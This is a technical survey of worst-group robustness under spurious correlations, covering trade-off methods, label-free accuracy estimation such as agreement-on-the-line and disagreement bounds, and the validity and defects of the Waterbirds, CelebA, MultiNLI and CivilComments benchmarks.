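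*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) explains why features matter by analysing Gaussian data in which the training set contains only the majority groups. Worst-group error then depends on the classifier's alignment with both the spurious feature and the core feature. Suppressing alignment with the spurious feature is not enough if alignment with the core feature stays weak.

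*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reduces a trained network's use of the spurious feature, with an adjustable rate controlling how much. On MetaShift, average accuracy and the accuracy of both classes rose together up to a rate of about 0.01. Extremely high rates changed which group was worst and eventually corrupted the model. The method worked better on Waterbirds and MetaShift than on CelebA, where visualisations showed the spurious features more intertwined with the rest, so removing gender information may also remove information about hair.

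Some versions of MetaShift test on backgrounds absent from training, so even their average accuracy is measured under distribution shift. Gains in both worst-group and average accuracy on MetaShift may therefore be little evidence about whether a method lowers accuracy when there is no shift.

The evidence suggests that, with present features, it is hard to raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA without losing a few points of average accuracy, while much of the loss on Waterbirds comes from weak features or a poor choice of method. Models well below the frontier can improve on both accuracies, as most of the 78 ERM models of Izmailov and colleagues appear to do. Among models on the frontier, higher worst-group accuracy always comes with lower average accuracy, so the accuracy-on-the-line claim cannot hold there.

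### Methods with an adjustable balance

Class scaling leaves the balance to the user, because a new factor takes seconds to find and the network stays the same. Wei and colleagues build the choice into the objective. They maximise the lowest weighted mean of the accuracies over all weights within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen reference. With equal weights as the reference, $\delta = 0$ gives group-balanced accuracy and a very large $\delta$ gives worst-group accuracy. Their CelebA results show what lies between:

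| Method | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.2% | 70.5% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| ERM with scaling | 89.1% | 85.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

A small $\delta$ suits a developer who expects group proportions to change somewhat but doesn't expect a test set of only blond men. The reference would have to be the training proportions to balance worst-group accuracy against average accuracy.

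In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) set the balance during training. Their method multiplies each group's loss by a number from a control vector and steers training towards making the scaled losses equal, so a group with a larger number should end with a lower loss. To reduce computation, they freeze a pretrained network and train only a small set of extra input vectors, called prompts.

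One study tuned prompts for two versions of CLIP on Waterbirds and compared a balanced control vector with one that favours the majority groups. It reported average and worst-group accuracy for each.

| CLIP image encoder | ERM | Majority favoured | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 97.4% / 84.3% | 97.0% / 90.2% | 95.6% / 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% / 64.6% | 83.3% / 78.4% | 81.8% / 79.8% |

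Raising the larger encoder's worst-group accuracy by the first 5.9 points lowers its average accuracy by 0.4 points, and raising it by the next 1.7 points lowers average accuracy by another 1.4. The ResNet's average accuracy also falls faster as its worst-group accuracy rises, as the calculated frontier predicts. Both accuracies are far higher for the larger encoder at every setting, so the choice of features matters more here than the choice of balance.

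Putting too much weight on a small group can lower both average and worst-group accuracy. With equal weights on CelebA, Phan and colleagues report 93.1% average and 91.7% worst-group accuracy. Doubling the weight on blond men raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6%, but non-blond men became the worst group at 91.1% and the average fell to 91.9%. Each new control vector also requires training a separate set of prompts, whereas scaling reuses one network.

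A developer still has to find the right balance between worst-group and average accuracy from limited data. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, last revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney study how closely a designer with a finite sample can approach any chosen point on a frontier between fairness and accuracy. They derive estimators with the best worst-case guarantee and show that sampling error affects the groups unequally. They also work out how to divide a fixed number of samples between groups, which matters for groups as small as the waterbirds on land.

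## Estimating worst-group accuracy without labels

Methods for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled data tend to overestimate it for minority groups. Most rely on the model's confidence or its agreement with other models. Models that depend on the same spurious attribute make the same mistakes, often confidently, so neither signal reveals the errors. Developers can get better estimates if they know either the class labels or the attribute and can label a small sample with both.

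### Which labels are missing

Measuring a group's accuracy requires each test example's class label and spurious attribute. A full group label includes the class, so a test set described as having group labels but no class labels can only be labeled with the attribute, such as the background.

| Known about the test data | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | Infer the attribute, then score each group | Errors in the inferred groups |
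| Attribute only | Estimate the missing classes separately for each value of the attribute | Needs reliable probabilities or a small labelled sample |
| Neither | Agreement, confidence or a disagreement bound | Covers a whole dataset, not its worst group |

Class labels alone put limits on worst-group accuracy. If a class has accuracy $A$ and its minority group makes up a share $p$ of it, the minority group's accuracy is at least

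$$
\max\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-p)}{p}\right),
$$

and the worse of the two groups cannot score above $A$. The hypothetical Waterbirds model from earlier was right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water. In the balanced test set its accuracy on waterbirds is 78.5%, which puts the worse group between 57% and 78.5%. With the training proportions, the same model scores 95.15% on waterbirds, and the range widens to between 3% and 95%. Worst-class accuracy can help to choose a stopping time, but it is a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy.

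Without either kind of label, every method depends on assumptions about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method works for all shifts. The same unlabelled images could result from a change in which inputs are common or in how common each class is, and the same classifier would have a different error rate in each case.

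### Agreement-on-the-line

Anyone can measure the agreement between two models without labels, since it is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use it to estimate accuracy on shifted data:

1. On held-out data from the training distribution, measure each network's accuracy and each pair's agreement.
2. On unlabelled shifted data, measure each pair's agreement again.
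3. Plot shifted against ordinary agreement on probit axes, with one point per pair, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. Apply the same slope and intercept to each network's accuracy:

$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b.
$$

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. For a network with 95% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and the accuracy line predicts 87.9%.

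The accuracy and agreement lines nearly coincided on most datasets where accuracy followed a linear trend. Where accuracy did not follow one, neither did agreement. On Camelyon17-WILDS, for example, $R^2$ was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A developer can therefore check the estimate by measuring how well the agreement line fits. The matching slopes and intercepts seem specific to neural networks, because other models, such as random forests, did not show them.

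A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the shifted agreement of each particular pair. Writing $z$ for a network's probit accuracy, it sets

$$
\frac{z_{\text{shifted}}+z'_{\text{shifted}}}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{shifted}}) + a\left(\frac{z_{\text{ordinary}}+z'_{\text{ordinary}}}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{ordinary}})\right)
$$

for every pair and solves all the equations together by least squares. This takes at least three models, which can be checkpoints from a single training run. The table compares its mean absolute error, in percentage points, with that of two confidence methods, which the section on confidence below explains.

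| Shifted data | ALine-D | Average thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

Baek and colleagues say the error is at most 2 points where agreement-on-the-line holds, but it is higher on CIFAR-10.2. Their method still has the lowest error on four of these five datasets.

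### How a shared shortcut inflates agreement

Liang and colleagues tested whether agreement matches accuracy on their six datasets, using 500 networks and 500 randomly chosen pairs. On the three datasets without a spurious correlation, agreement and accuracy followed almost the same curve. On the three with one (MetaShift, Waterbirds and the first CIFAR set), both curves were moon-shaped, but the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so estimates from agreement would be systematically too high. Waterbirds is the only one of the four benchmarks in this test, and its minority there is all the images with one background, including both kinds of bird, rather than a single group.

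Simple arithmetic shows how the overestimate arises. Suppose two classifiers with two classes to choose from are each 60% accurate on a minority group. If their errors are independent, both are right on 36% of the group and both are wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52%. If the background misleads both of them on the same 40% of the images, they agree on the whole group. In general, if each has error rate $e$ and a share $\kappa$ of one classifier's errors are also errors of the other, then

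$$
\text{agreement} = 1 - 2e(1-\kappa).
$$

| Share of errors in common, $\kappa$ | Accuracy of each | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to errors that are no longer independent. The formula suggests a slightly different condition, because agreement equals accuracy only when the classifiers share half their errors. Fully independent errors would make agreement too low in this example.

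The line can be misleading even if it is straight. The next table shows hypothetical pairs of equally accurate networks that share half their errors on ordinary data and 90% of their errors on the minority group.

| Ordinary accuracy and agreement | Minority accuracy | Minority agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0% | 50% | 90% |
| 96.7% | 60% | 92% |
| 98.0% | 70% | 94% |

The agreement points lie almost exactly on a line on probit axes, so they pass the check, but the estimates are 24 to 40 percentage points too high. The check would probably work better on the datasets of Liang and colleagues, where the agreement points visibly curve.

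Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, point out that comparing a model with one "check" model overestimates accuracy when the two make similar mistakes. Their method instead trains a set of models and flags the test examples on which most of the set disagrees with the original model. It then gives these examples new labels, trains another set that tends to disagree with the original model on them, and repeats. On iWildCam, this cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

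The guarantee requires the new models to either predict correctly or disagree with one another on the mistakes not yet found. This condition may not hold under a spurious correlation, because models trained on the same skewed data may all classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. Retraining could still help if the first few mistakes found lead the new models to rely on the bird rather than the background.

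### Confident and wrong on minority examples

Average confidence is the mean probability that a network assigns to its predictions. It approximates accuracy if the network is calibrated on the test data, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Garg and colleagues count confident predictions instead of averaging their probabilities. Their method, average thresholded confidence, gives each example a score $s(x)$, such as the probability of the predicted class. It chooses the threshold $t$ on labelled ordinary data and applies it to the shifted data:

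$$
P_{\text{ordinary}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr) = P_{\text{ordinary}}\bigl(f(x)\ne y\bigr), \qquad
\text{estimated accuracy} = P_{\text{shifted}}\bigl(s(x)\ge t\bigr).
$$

If a network gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong, $t$ is just above the 50th lowest score. If 200 of 1,000 new examples score below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Garg and colleagues report estimation errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, across corrupted images, re-collected test sets and new subpopulations.

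Both methods fail in the Gaussian example from the previous section, in which the attribute matches the label 95% of the time. With $\mu = 1$, the classifier with the best average accuracy adds $\ln 19 = 2.94$ to the log-odds of the class the attribute favours. In a typical minority example, the core score adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct class, so the classifier predicts the wrong class with log-odds of 0.94, or 72% confidence.

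| | Ordinary data | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 96% | 32% |
| Average confidence | 96% | 79% |
| Average thresholded confidence ($t$ = 74%) | 96% | 64% |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated on ordinary data. Its confidence is justified there because the attribute usually predicts the correct label, but a minority group contains only the cases in which the attribute predicts the wrong one. Real networks are often overconfident too, which would add to the overestimate.

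### A bound based on disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that existing methods usually overestimate accuracy, and by more when true accuracy is low. They therefore look for a cautious upper limit on the error. For two classifiers $h$ and $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$
\Delta(h,h') = \text{disagreement on shifted data} - \text{disagreement on ordinary data}.
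$$

Treating the true labels $y^*$ as another classifier, the error of $h$ on shifted data is exactly its ordinary error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. The true labels are missing, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $h$ on ordinary data and disagree with it on shifted data. Their central assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. With $n_S$ ordinary and $n_T$ shifted examples, it then follows with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

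$$
\text{error}_{\text{shifted}} \le \text{error}_{\text{ordinary}} + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},
$$

where the first two terms on the right are sample values.

For example, with 1,000 ordinary images, the 2,897 Waterbirds test photographs on land, and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 10 points. If a network has 5% ordinary error and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the ordinary images and 40% of the land photographs, the bound on its error on land is $5 + (40 - 3) + 10 = 52\%$, so its accuracy there should be at least 48%.

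The next table gives results across 11 image datasets, none of which are among the four benchmarks. Rosenfeld and Garg computed the bound with two critics, one using the network's full features and the other using only its class scores. The results exclude domain-adversarial training, which makes the assumption less likely to hold because it makes features from the two datasets hard to tell apart.

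| Method | Mean absolute error | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Bound, class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Bound, full features | 28.1 points | 100% |

Their assumption is plausible on Waterbirds if the critic uses the full features. Last-layer retraining experiments show that a linear classifier on ERM features can recognise most birds against either background. Such a classifier would agree with the original network on most majority-group images and disagree on many minority-group images. A critic that sees only the class scores has much less information, because a binary classifier's two scores may already combine bird and background into a single number. The tighter version of the bound could therefore fail where a spurious correlation is strong.

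Even a valid bound applies only to the unlabelled sample as a whole. The hypothetical Waterbirds model was 90.7% accurate on photographs with land backgrounds but only 60% accurate on the waterbirds among them, so a bound for all the land photographs might not hold for the waterbirds.

### Estimating the missing classes when the attribute is known

If the developer knows which photographs show land, the accuracy on waterbirds among them is

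$$
\frac{\text{waterbirds on land that the network calls waterbirds}}{\text{all waterbirds on land}}.
$$

The denominator is the sum of the probabilities of "waterbird" over all land photographs, and the numerator is the same sum over only those that the network classifies as waterbirds. In the Gaussian example, this gives the correct 32% if the unlabelled data follow the training distribution. The same probabilities that failed on the minority groups alone work here because the calculation also includes the many examples on which the attribute predicts the label correctly.

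A real network's probabilities have to be checked against labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) does this with a method called Infairness. From a small labelled sample, the method estimates how likely each class is, given the model's score, the attribute and other available variables. It uses these estimated probabilities in place of the missing labels and averages them over the unlabelled examples that share the attribute.

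Consider an invented set of 10,000 land photographs, of which a network calls 400 waterbirds and 9,600 landbirds.

| Source of the probabilities | Waterbirds among the 400 | Waterbirds among the 9,600 | Estimated accuracy on waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | 90% | 3% | 56% |
| Network's own confidence | 99% | 0.5% | 89% |

The estimate depends mostly on the small share of waterbirds among predicted landbirds, which is hard to measure. If the 3% comes from 9 waterbirds in 300 labelled photographs, its standard error is about one percentage point. The estimated accuracy would be about 65% if the share were 2% and about 48% if it were 4%. Unlabelled photographs cannot remove this uncertainty, although other variables that help to identify waterbirds can reduce it.

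Infairness covers several fairness measures and does not single out the worst group. Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to estimate worst-group accuracy directly without labels, and more work concerns training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for instance, distinguishes training methods that use group labels to fit the model from those that use them only for tuning and early stopping.

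### Inferring the groups first

A developer who has class labels but no attribute labels can predict the attribute and then measure accuracy in each inferred group. How hard this is depends on the benchmark. In MultiNLI, the attribute is the presence of one of four words, so a text search recovers the groups without error. But a keyword search on CivilComments would probably miss indirect references to an identity. Waterbirds requires a classifier for the background, and CelebA requires one for gender.

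Existing group-inference methods were designed for training, and some are unsuitable for evaluation. Just Train Twice uses the examples a network misclassifies as the minority group, so the same network would score 0% on that group by construction, and a similar network would score much too low. SPARE avoids this by clustering a network's outputs within each class early in training, when the outputs still mostly reflect the spurious attribute. Spread Spurious Attribute also avoids it by learning to predict groups from labelled examples and then from its own confident predictions.

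According to Joshi and colleagues, Just Train Twice and SPARE do worse on spurious features learned later in training because they wrongly assign many minority examples to the majority. They also found that more accurate inferred groups generally led to higher worst-group accuracy after training. Checking the inferred groups against a labelled validation set could therefore replace many full training runs and reduce the compute needed for tuning by a factor of about 100. These findings concern training, however, and there seem to be no published figures for how far accuracy on inferred groups differs from true worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks.

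To estimate the likely error, suppose that 6% of blond faces are men, as in CelebA, and that a network recognises blond hair on 45% of these men and 95% of the women. Suppose also that a gender classifier errs equally often on men and women, and that its mistakes are independent of the network's.

| Errors of the gender classifier | Men among the inferred blond men | Measured accuracy on "blond men" |
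|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 2% | 76% | 57% |
| 5% | 55% | 68% |

The estimate for the rare group is distorted most, because even a small share of the women, misclassified as men, is large compared with the number of men. On the balanced Waterbirds test set, a background classifier with 2% errors would change the hypothetical model's estimated worst-group accuracy only from 60% to 60.7%. A developer who knows the gender classifier's error rates can recover the true accuracies by solving two equations, one for each inferred gender. This correction fails if the gender classifier and the network tend to misclassify the same faces.

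Inferred groups can also reduce the amount of hand labelling. At an accuracy near 50%, a standard error of 5 points requires about 100 blond men. Finding them would take about 1,700 checks of random blond faces, but only about 130 checks of blond faces that the 2%-error classifier marks as men. The sample would miss the 2% of blond men whom the classifier marks as women.

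## Whether the benchmarks can test the claim

Plots on these four benchmarks can show that accuracy on the line fails under some shifts, but not how often it fails. Researchers built or adapted each dataset because a spurious attribute misleads standard training on it, so the four are a biased sample of the shifts a model might encounter in deployment. The datasets also have defects, and the training methods that work best differ from one dataset to another.

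### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, ask whether a benchmark can fairly compare methods for reducing reliance on spurious attributes. They set three requirements:

- **ERM failure.** ERM models must do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracies across groups.
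- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies. The measure is the standard deviation of those accuracies across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** Two benchmarks should rank methods similarly if the spurious correlation makes them difficult to a similar degree, and differently if it does not.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model by ERM and another with group reweighting. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the true labels of the worst test group:

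$$
K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{inputs, ERM model})}.
$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation causes much of the harm. Bell and colleagues tested altered versions of Waterbirds and found that $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Measuring only the correlation between background and label would miss the effect of noise.

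They define the agreement between two benchmarks as the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies on the two. A benchmark's convergent validity is the rate at which its agreement with the others falls as the difference in $K$ between them grows.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure (points) | Discriminative power (points) | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0% |
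| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | Deep feature reweighting, 87.8% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO, 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO, 75.6% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI lacks convergent validity and that the other three benchmarks meet all the requirements. They attribute MultiNLI's failure to its use for a purpose its creators never intended, not to the dataset itself.

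The verdict on MultiNLI is uncertain because its $K$ comes from BERT, while $K$ on the image benchmarks comes from ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues say that such values are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the set, and its pass is uncertain for the same reason.

The high score for Waterbirds also needs some discounting, because one of the comparison datasets, Citybirds, is a near-copy. Bell and colleagues made it by running the Waterbirds code with urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same group sizes and the same $K$. The two datasets share the top score for convergent validity. If methods rank similarly on both, as one would expect, that agreement alone raises both scores.

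A dataset can be useless for comparing methods and still be good evidence about accuracy on the line. Bell and colleagues reject ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying reliance on backgrounds, partly because ERM does about equally well on all its groups. That is a sensible reason to exclude it when comparing remedies, since they would have little to improve. But testing the accuracy-on-the-line claim only on datasets where ERM fails a group would leave out many of the cases in which the claim is likely to hold.

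### Disagreement over the best method

Bell and colleagues also compared the published SubpopBench results across datasets. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The methods' scores on NICO++ have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, less than the standard error of about 7 points in each score, so sampling error could produce that spread even if all the methods were equally good. (Testing every method on the same images removes part of that error.)

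The best method on Waterbirds is also uncertain. Deep feature reweighting scored highest in the published results, but LISA scored highest in the new runs, where four methods scored between 84.8% and 87.0%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. In their test, this rule did at least as well as two kinds of averaging on five of eight datasets, including one tie. The gains were small. On CelebA, the rule beat the average over all benchmarks by 0.2 points, which amounts to less than one photograph in the group of blond men.

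### When a test set cannot reveal the problem

The opposite complaint is that many popular benchmarks penalise reliance on spurious features too little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best specialised methods on all seven of its datasets. One could conclude that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

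Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make the spurious correlations harmful. A model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on such a benchmark. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and argue that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Salaudeen gives one such condition in an earlier form of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

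The Gaussian example from the discussion of trade-offs shows why a mild shift is not enough. The attribute matches the label in 95% of training examples, and the core feature is fairly noisy ($\mu = 1$). The classifier with the best average accuracy uses the attribute, and the table compares it with one that ignores the attribute.

| Test examples whose attribute matches the label | Accuracy using the attribute | Accuracy ignoring it |
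|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% |
| 0% | 31.8% | 84.1% |

The ranking changes at a match of about 77%. On a test set with an 80% match, the classifier that uses the attribute would still rank higher, even though it misclassifies most minority examples.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. It could therefore miss untreated patients, and a test set in which most sick patients already had tubes would hide the failure.

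Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most showed accuracy on the line, which by their criterion suggests that those datasets are misspecified. They recommend using datasets that don't show this pattern, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

Waterbirds and CelebA do not have this fault, because their worst group normally contains only examples in which the attribute misleads, like the last row of the table. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) groups both with datasets that have simple, strongly shifting spurious signals, in contrast to the subtler shifts in DomainBed.

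Yet the 78 ERM models of Izmailov and colleagues form a mostly rising trend on Waterbirds. I think this counts against treating a rising line as proof of misspecification. Those networks differ greatly in feature quality, and in the two-feature toy model such networks lie on a rising line even if they all rely on the background equally. The argument works better for models that differ mainly in how much they use the spurious feature.

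Circularity is also a problem, because if researchers keep only the benchmarks without a line, they can no longer use those benchmarks to estimate how common lines are.

Whether a benchmark tests robustness depends as much on its training data as on its test data. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label. In its usual version, this relation holds in two domains and reverses in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the standard methods have poor accuracy in the reversed domain. Adding another domain with the usual relation did not help, but adding one with a reversed relation brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to that in the typical one. A benchmark of this kind therefore tests robustness only if the training data contain no reversed examples.

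Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offer partial support. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's finding that models given all available features outperform models given only the causes of the outcome. In the datasets with the largest gaps, many non-causal features kept nearly the same relation to the outcome across domains, while several supposedly causal ones did not. In a simulation, the model given all features performed better when the non-causal relation stayed fixed, and the model given only the causal feature performed better when that relation changed sign.

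But Machlanski and colleagues also point out that a non-causal relation can be stable across all the environments a study considers. A benchmark on which worst-group and average accuracy fall along a line may be the realistic one for a developer whose deployments resemble those environments.

### Failures inside a test set that follows the line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* searches each shifted test set for the subset of a given size on which the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is lowest. The table gives the largest subset found with a correlation below about −0.3.

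| Dataset | Models | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| VLCS (objects, new collection) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (animals, new camera) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects, drawn as sketches) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

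The researchers chose the examples with one set of models and tested them on others to guard against chance findings. Random subsets of the same size still showed the strong positive correlation. On PACS, however, the researchers found little.

The shares overstate how many examples cause the failure, though. A comment that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's accuracy, so it barely changes the correlation. A subset of 25,000 comments could contain 24,000 of these and 1,000 on which better models do worse.

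Some of those 1,000 might have the wrong label. If a harmless comment is labeled "toxic", a model gets credit only if it misjudges the comment, so better models score lower. To check the effect of general difficulty, the researchers tried the examples that models misclassified most often and found only a weak correlation. But nearly all models miss those examples, so the check provides little evidence about wrong labels on comments that only the better models judge correctly.

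### Defects in the four datasets

**Waterbirds.** Each image is a cut-out bird pasted onto a background, so the bird's lighting and edges may not match the scene. This may make it easier for a network to separate the bird from the background than in an ordinary photograph, which could help explain why refitting the last layer works so well here. The split between waterbirds and landbirds is also debatable, since a kingfisher hunts over water but would count as a landbird.

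A mistake in the sorting mislabels every image of a species. The source dataset has 200 species, with about 29 test images each. If one landbird species were on the waterbird list by mistake, about 14 of its images would be among the 642 test waterbirds on land, and a network that recognised those birds correctly would lose about 2 points of accuracy in that group.

**CelebA.** Wrong hair labels affect the rarest group most. The training set has about 67,000 non-blond men and 1,387 blond men. If annotators had labeled 0.5% of the non-blond men as blond, those faces, about 330 of them, would make up almost a quarter of the "blond men". The share of wrong labels in the test set is probably smaller. The best refitted networks match the labels for at least 92% of the 180 blond men there, so unless the networks have learned the annotators' mistakes, at most about 14 of those labels can be wrong.

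Bell and colleagues have a different objection and say that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking. They consider its gender attribute, a binary judgement by annotators, potentially harmful to non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

**MultiNLI.** The four-word rule misses "not", contractions such as "isn't", and words such as "without", so it puts "The man isn't asleep" in a group without negation. It detects its four words accurately but is a poor measure of negation. Bell and colleagues found that $K$ becomes less able to detect a spurious correlation as errors in the attribute increase, so the rule may be one reason for MultiNLI's low value.

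**CivilComments.** Toxicity is a matter of opinion, so the label of a borderline comment depends on who rated it. Suppose 40% of raters would call a comment toxic, and nine raters chosen at random vote on it. The majority would call it toxic 27% of the time, and two separate panels of nine would disagree 39% of the time.

Random errors in test labels would flatten a line more than bend it. If a share $\eta$ of a group's binary labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

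$$
\eta + (1-2\eta)\,a .
$$

If 10% of test labels are wrong, the slope on raw axes shrinks by a fifth and a perfect model scores 90%. Errors in training labels can have a larger effect. Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make the correlation negative. A downward-sloping stretch on CelebA or CivilComments might therefore be due partly to label noise as well as to the spurious attribute.

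### What a constructed shift can isolate

The artificiality of Waterbirds is also its main advantage, because researchers can replace the background with plain grey, or regenerate the dataset with a weaker correlation, without changing the birds. In Camelyon17-WILDS, hospitals may differ in their scanners, slide staining and patients, so when accuracy departs from the linear trend, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

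*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* uses such a control on ColoredMNIST, comparing ERM with a model that sees only grey digits and so cannot use colour. With 500 training examples, ERM scored 69.0% on shifted data and the grey model scored 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%. The gap, which fell from 13 points to 3, measures how much colour harmed ERM's accuracy. No natural shift offers such a clean comparison.

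The size of the effect depends on how the benchmark is constructed. The 95% match between bird type and background in Waterbirds is a setting in a script, and a different setting would have given a different slope in the plot by Izmailov and colleagues. A bend or a flat stretch may also appear in other data, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

Newer benchmarks extend this control. Spawrious, by Lynch and colleagues, uses generated pictures of dogs instead of pasted cut-outs, and its designers can still set the strength of the correlation. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses it in three versions, one for each feature alone and one with both, which has eight groups. Comparing the versions can show whether a method that reduces reliance on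 the background increases reliance on the object, which Waterbirds cannot test. SpuCoSun, by Joshi and colleagues, controls how early in training networks learn the spurious feature.
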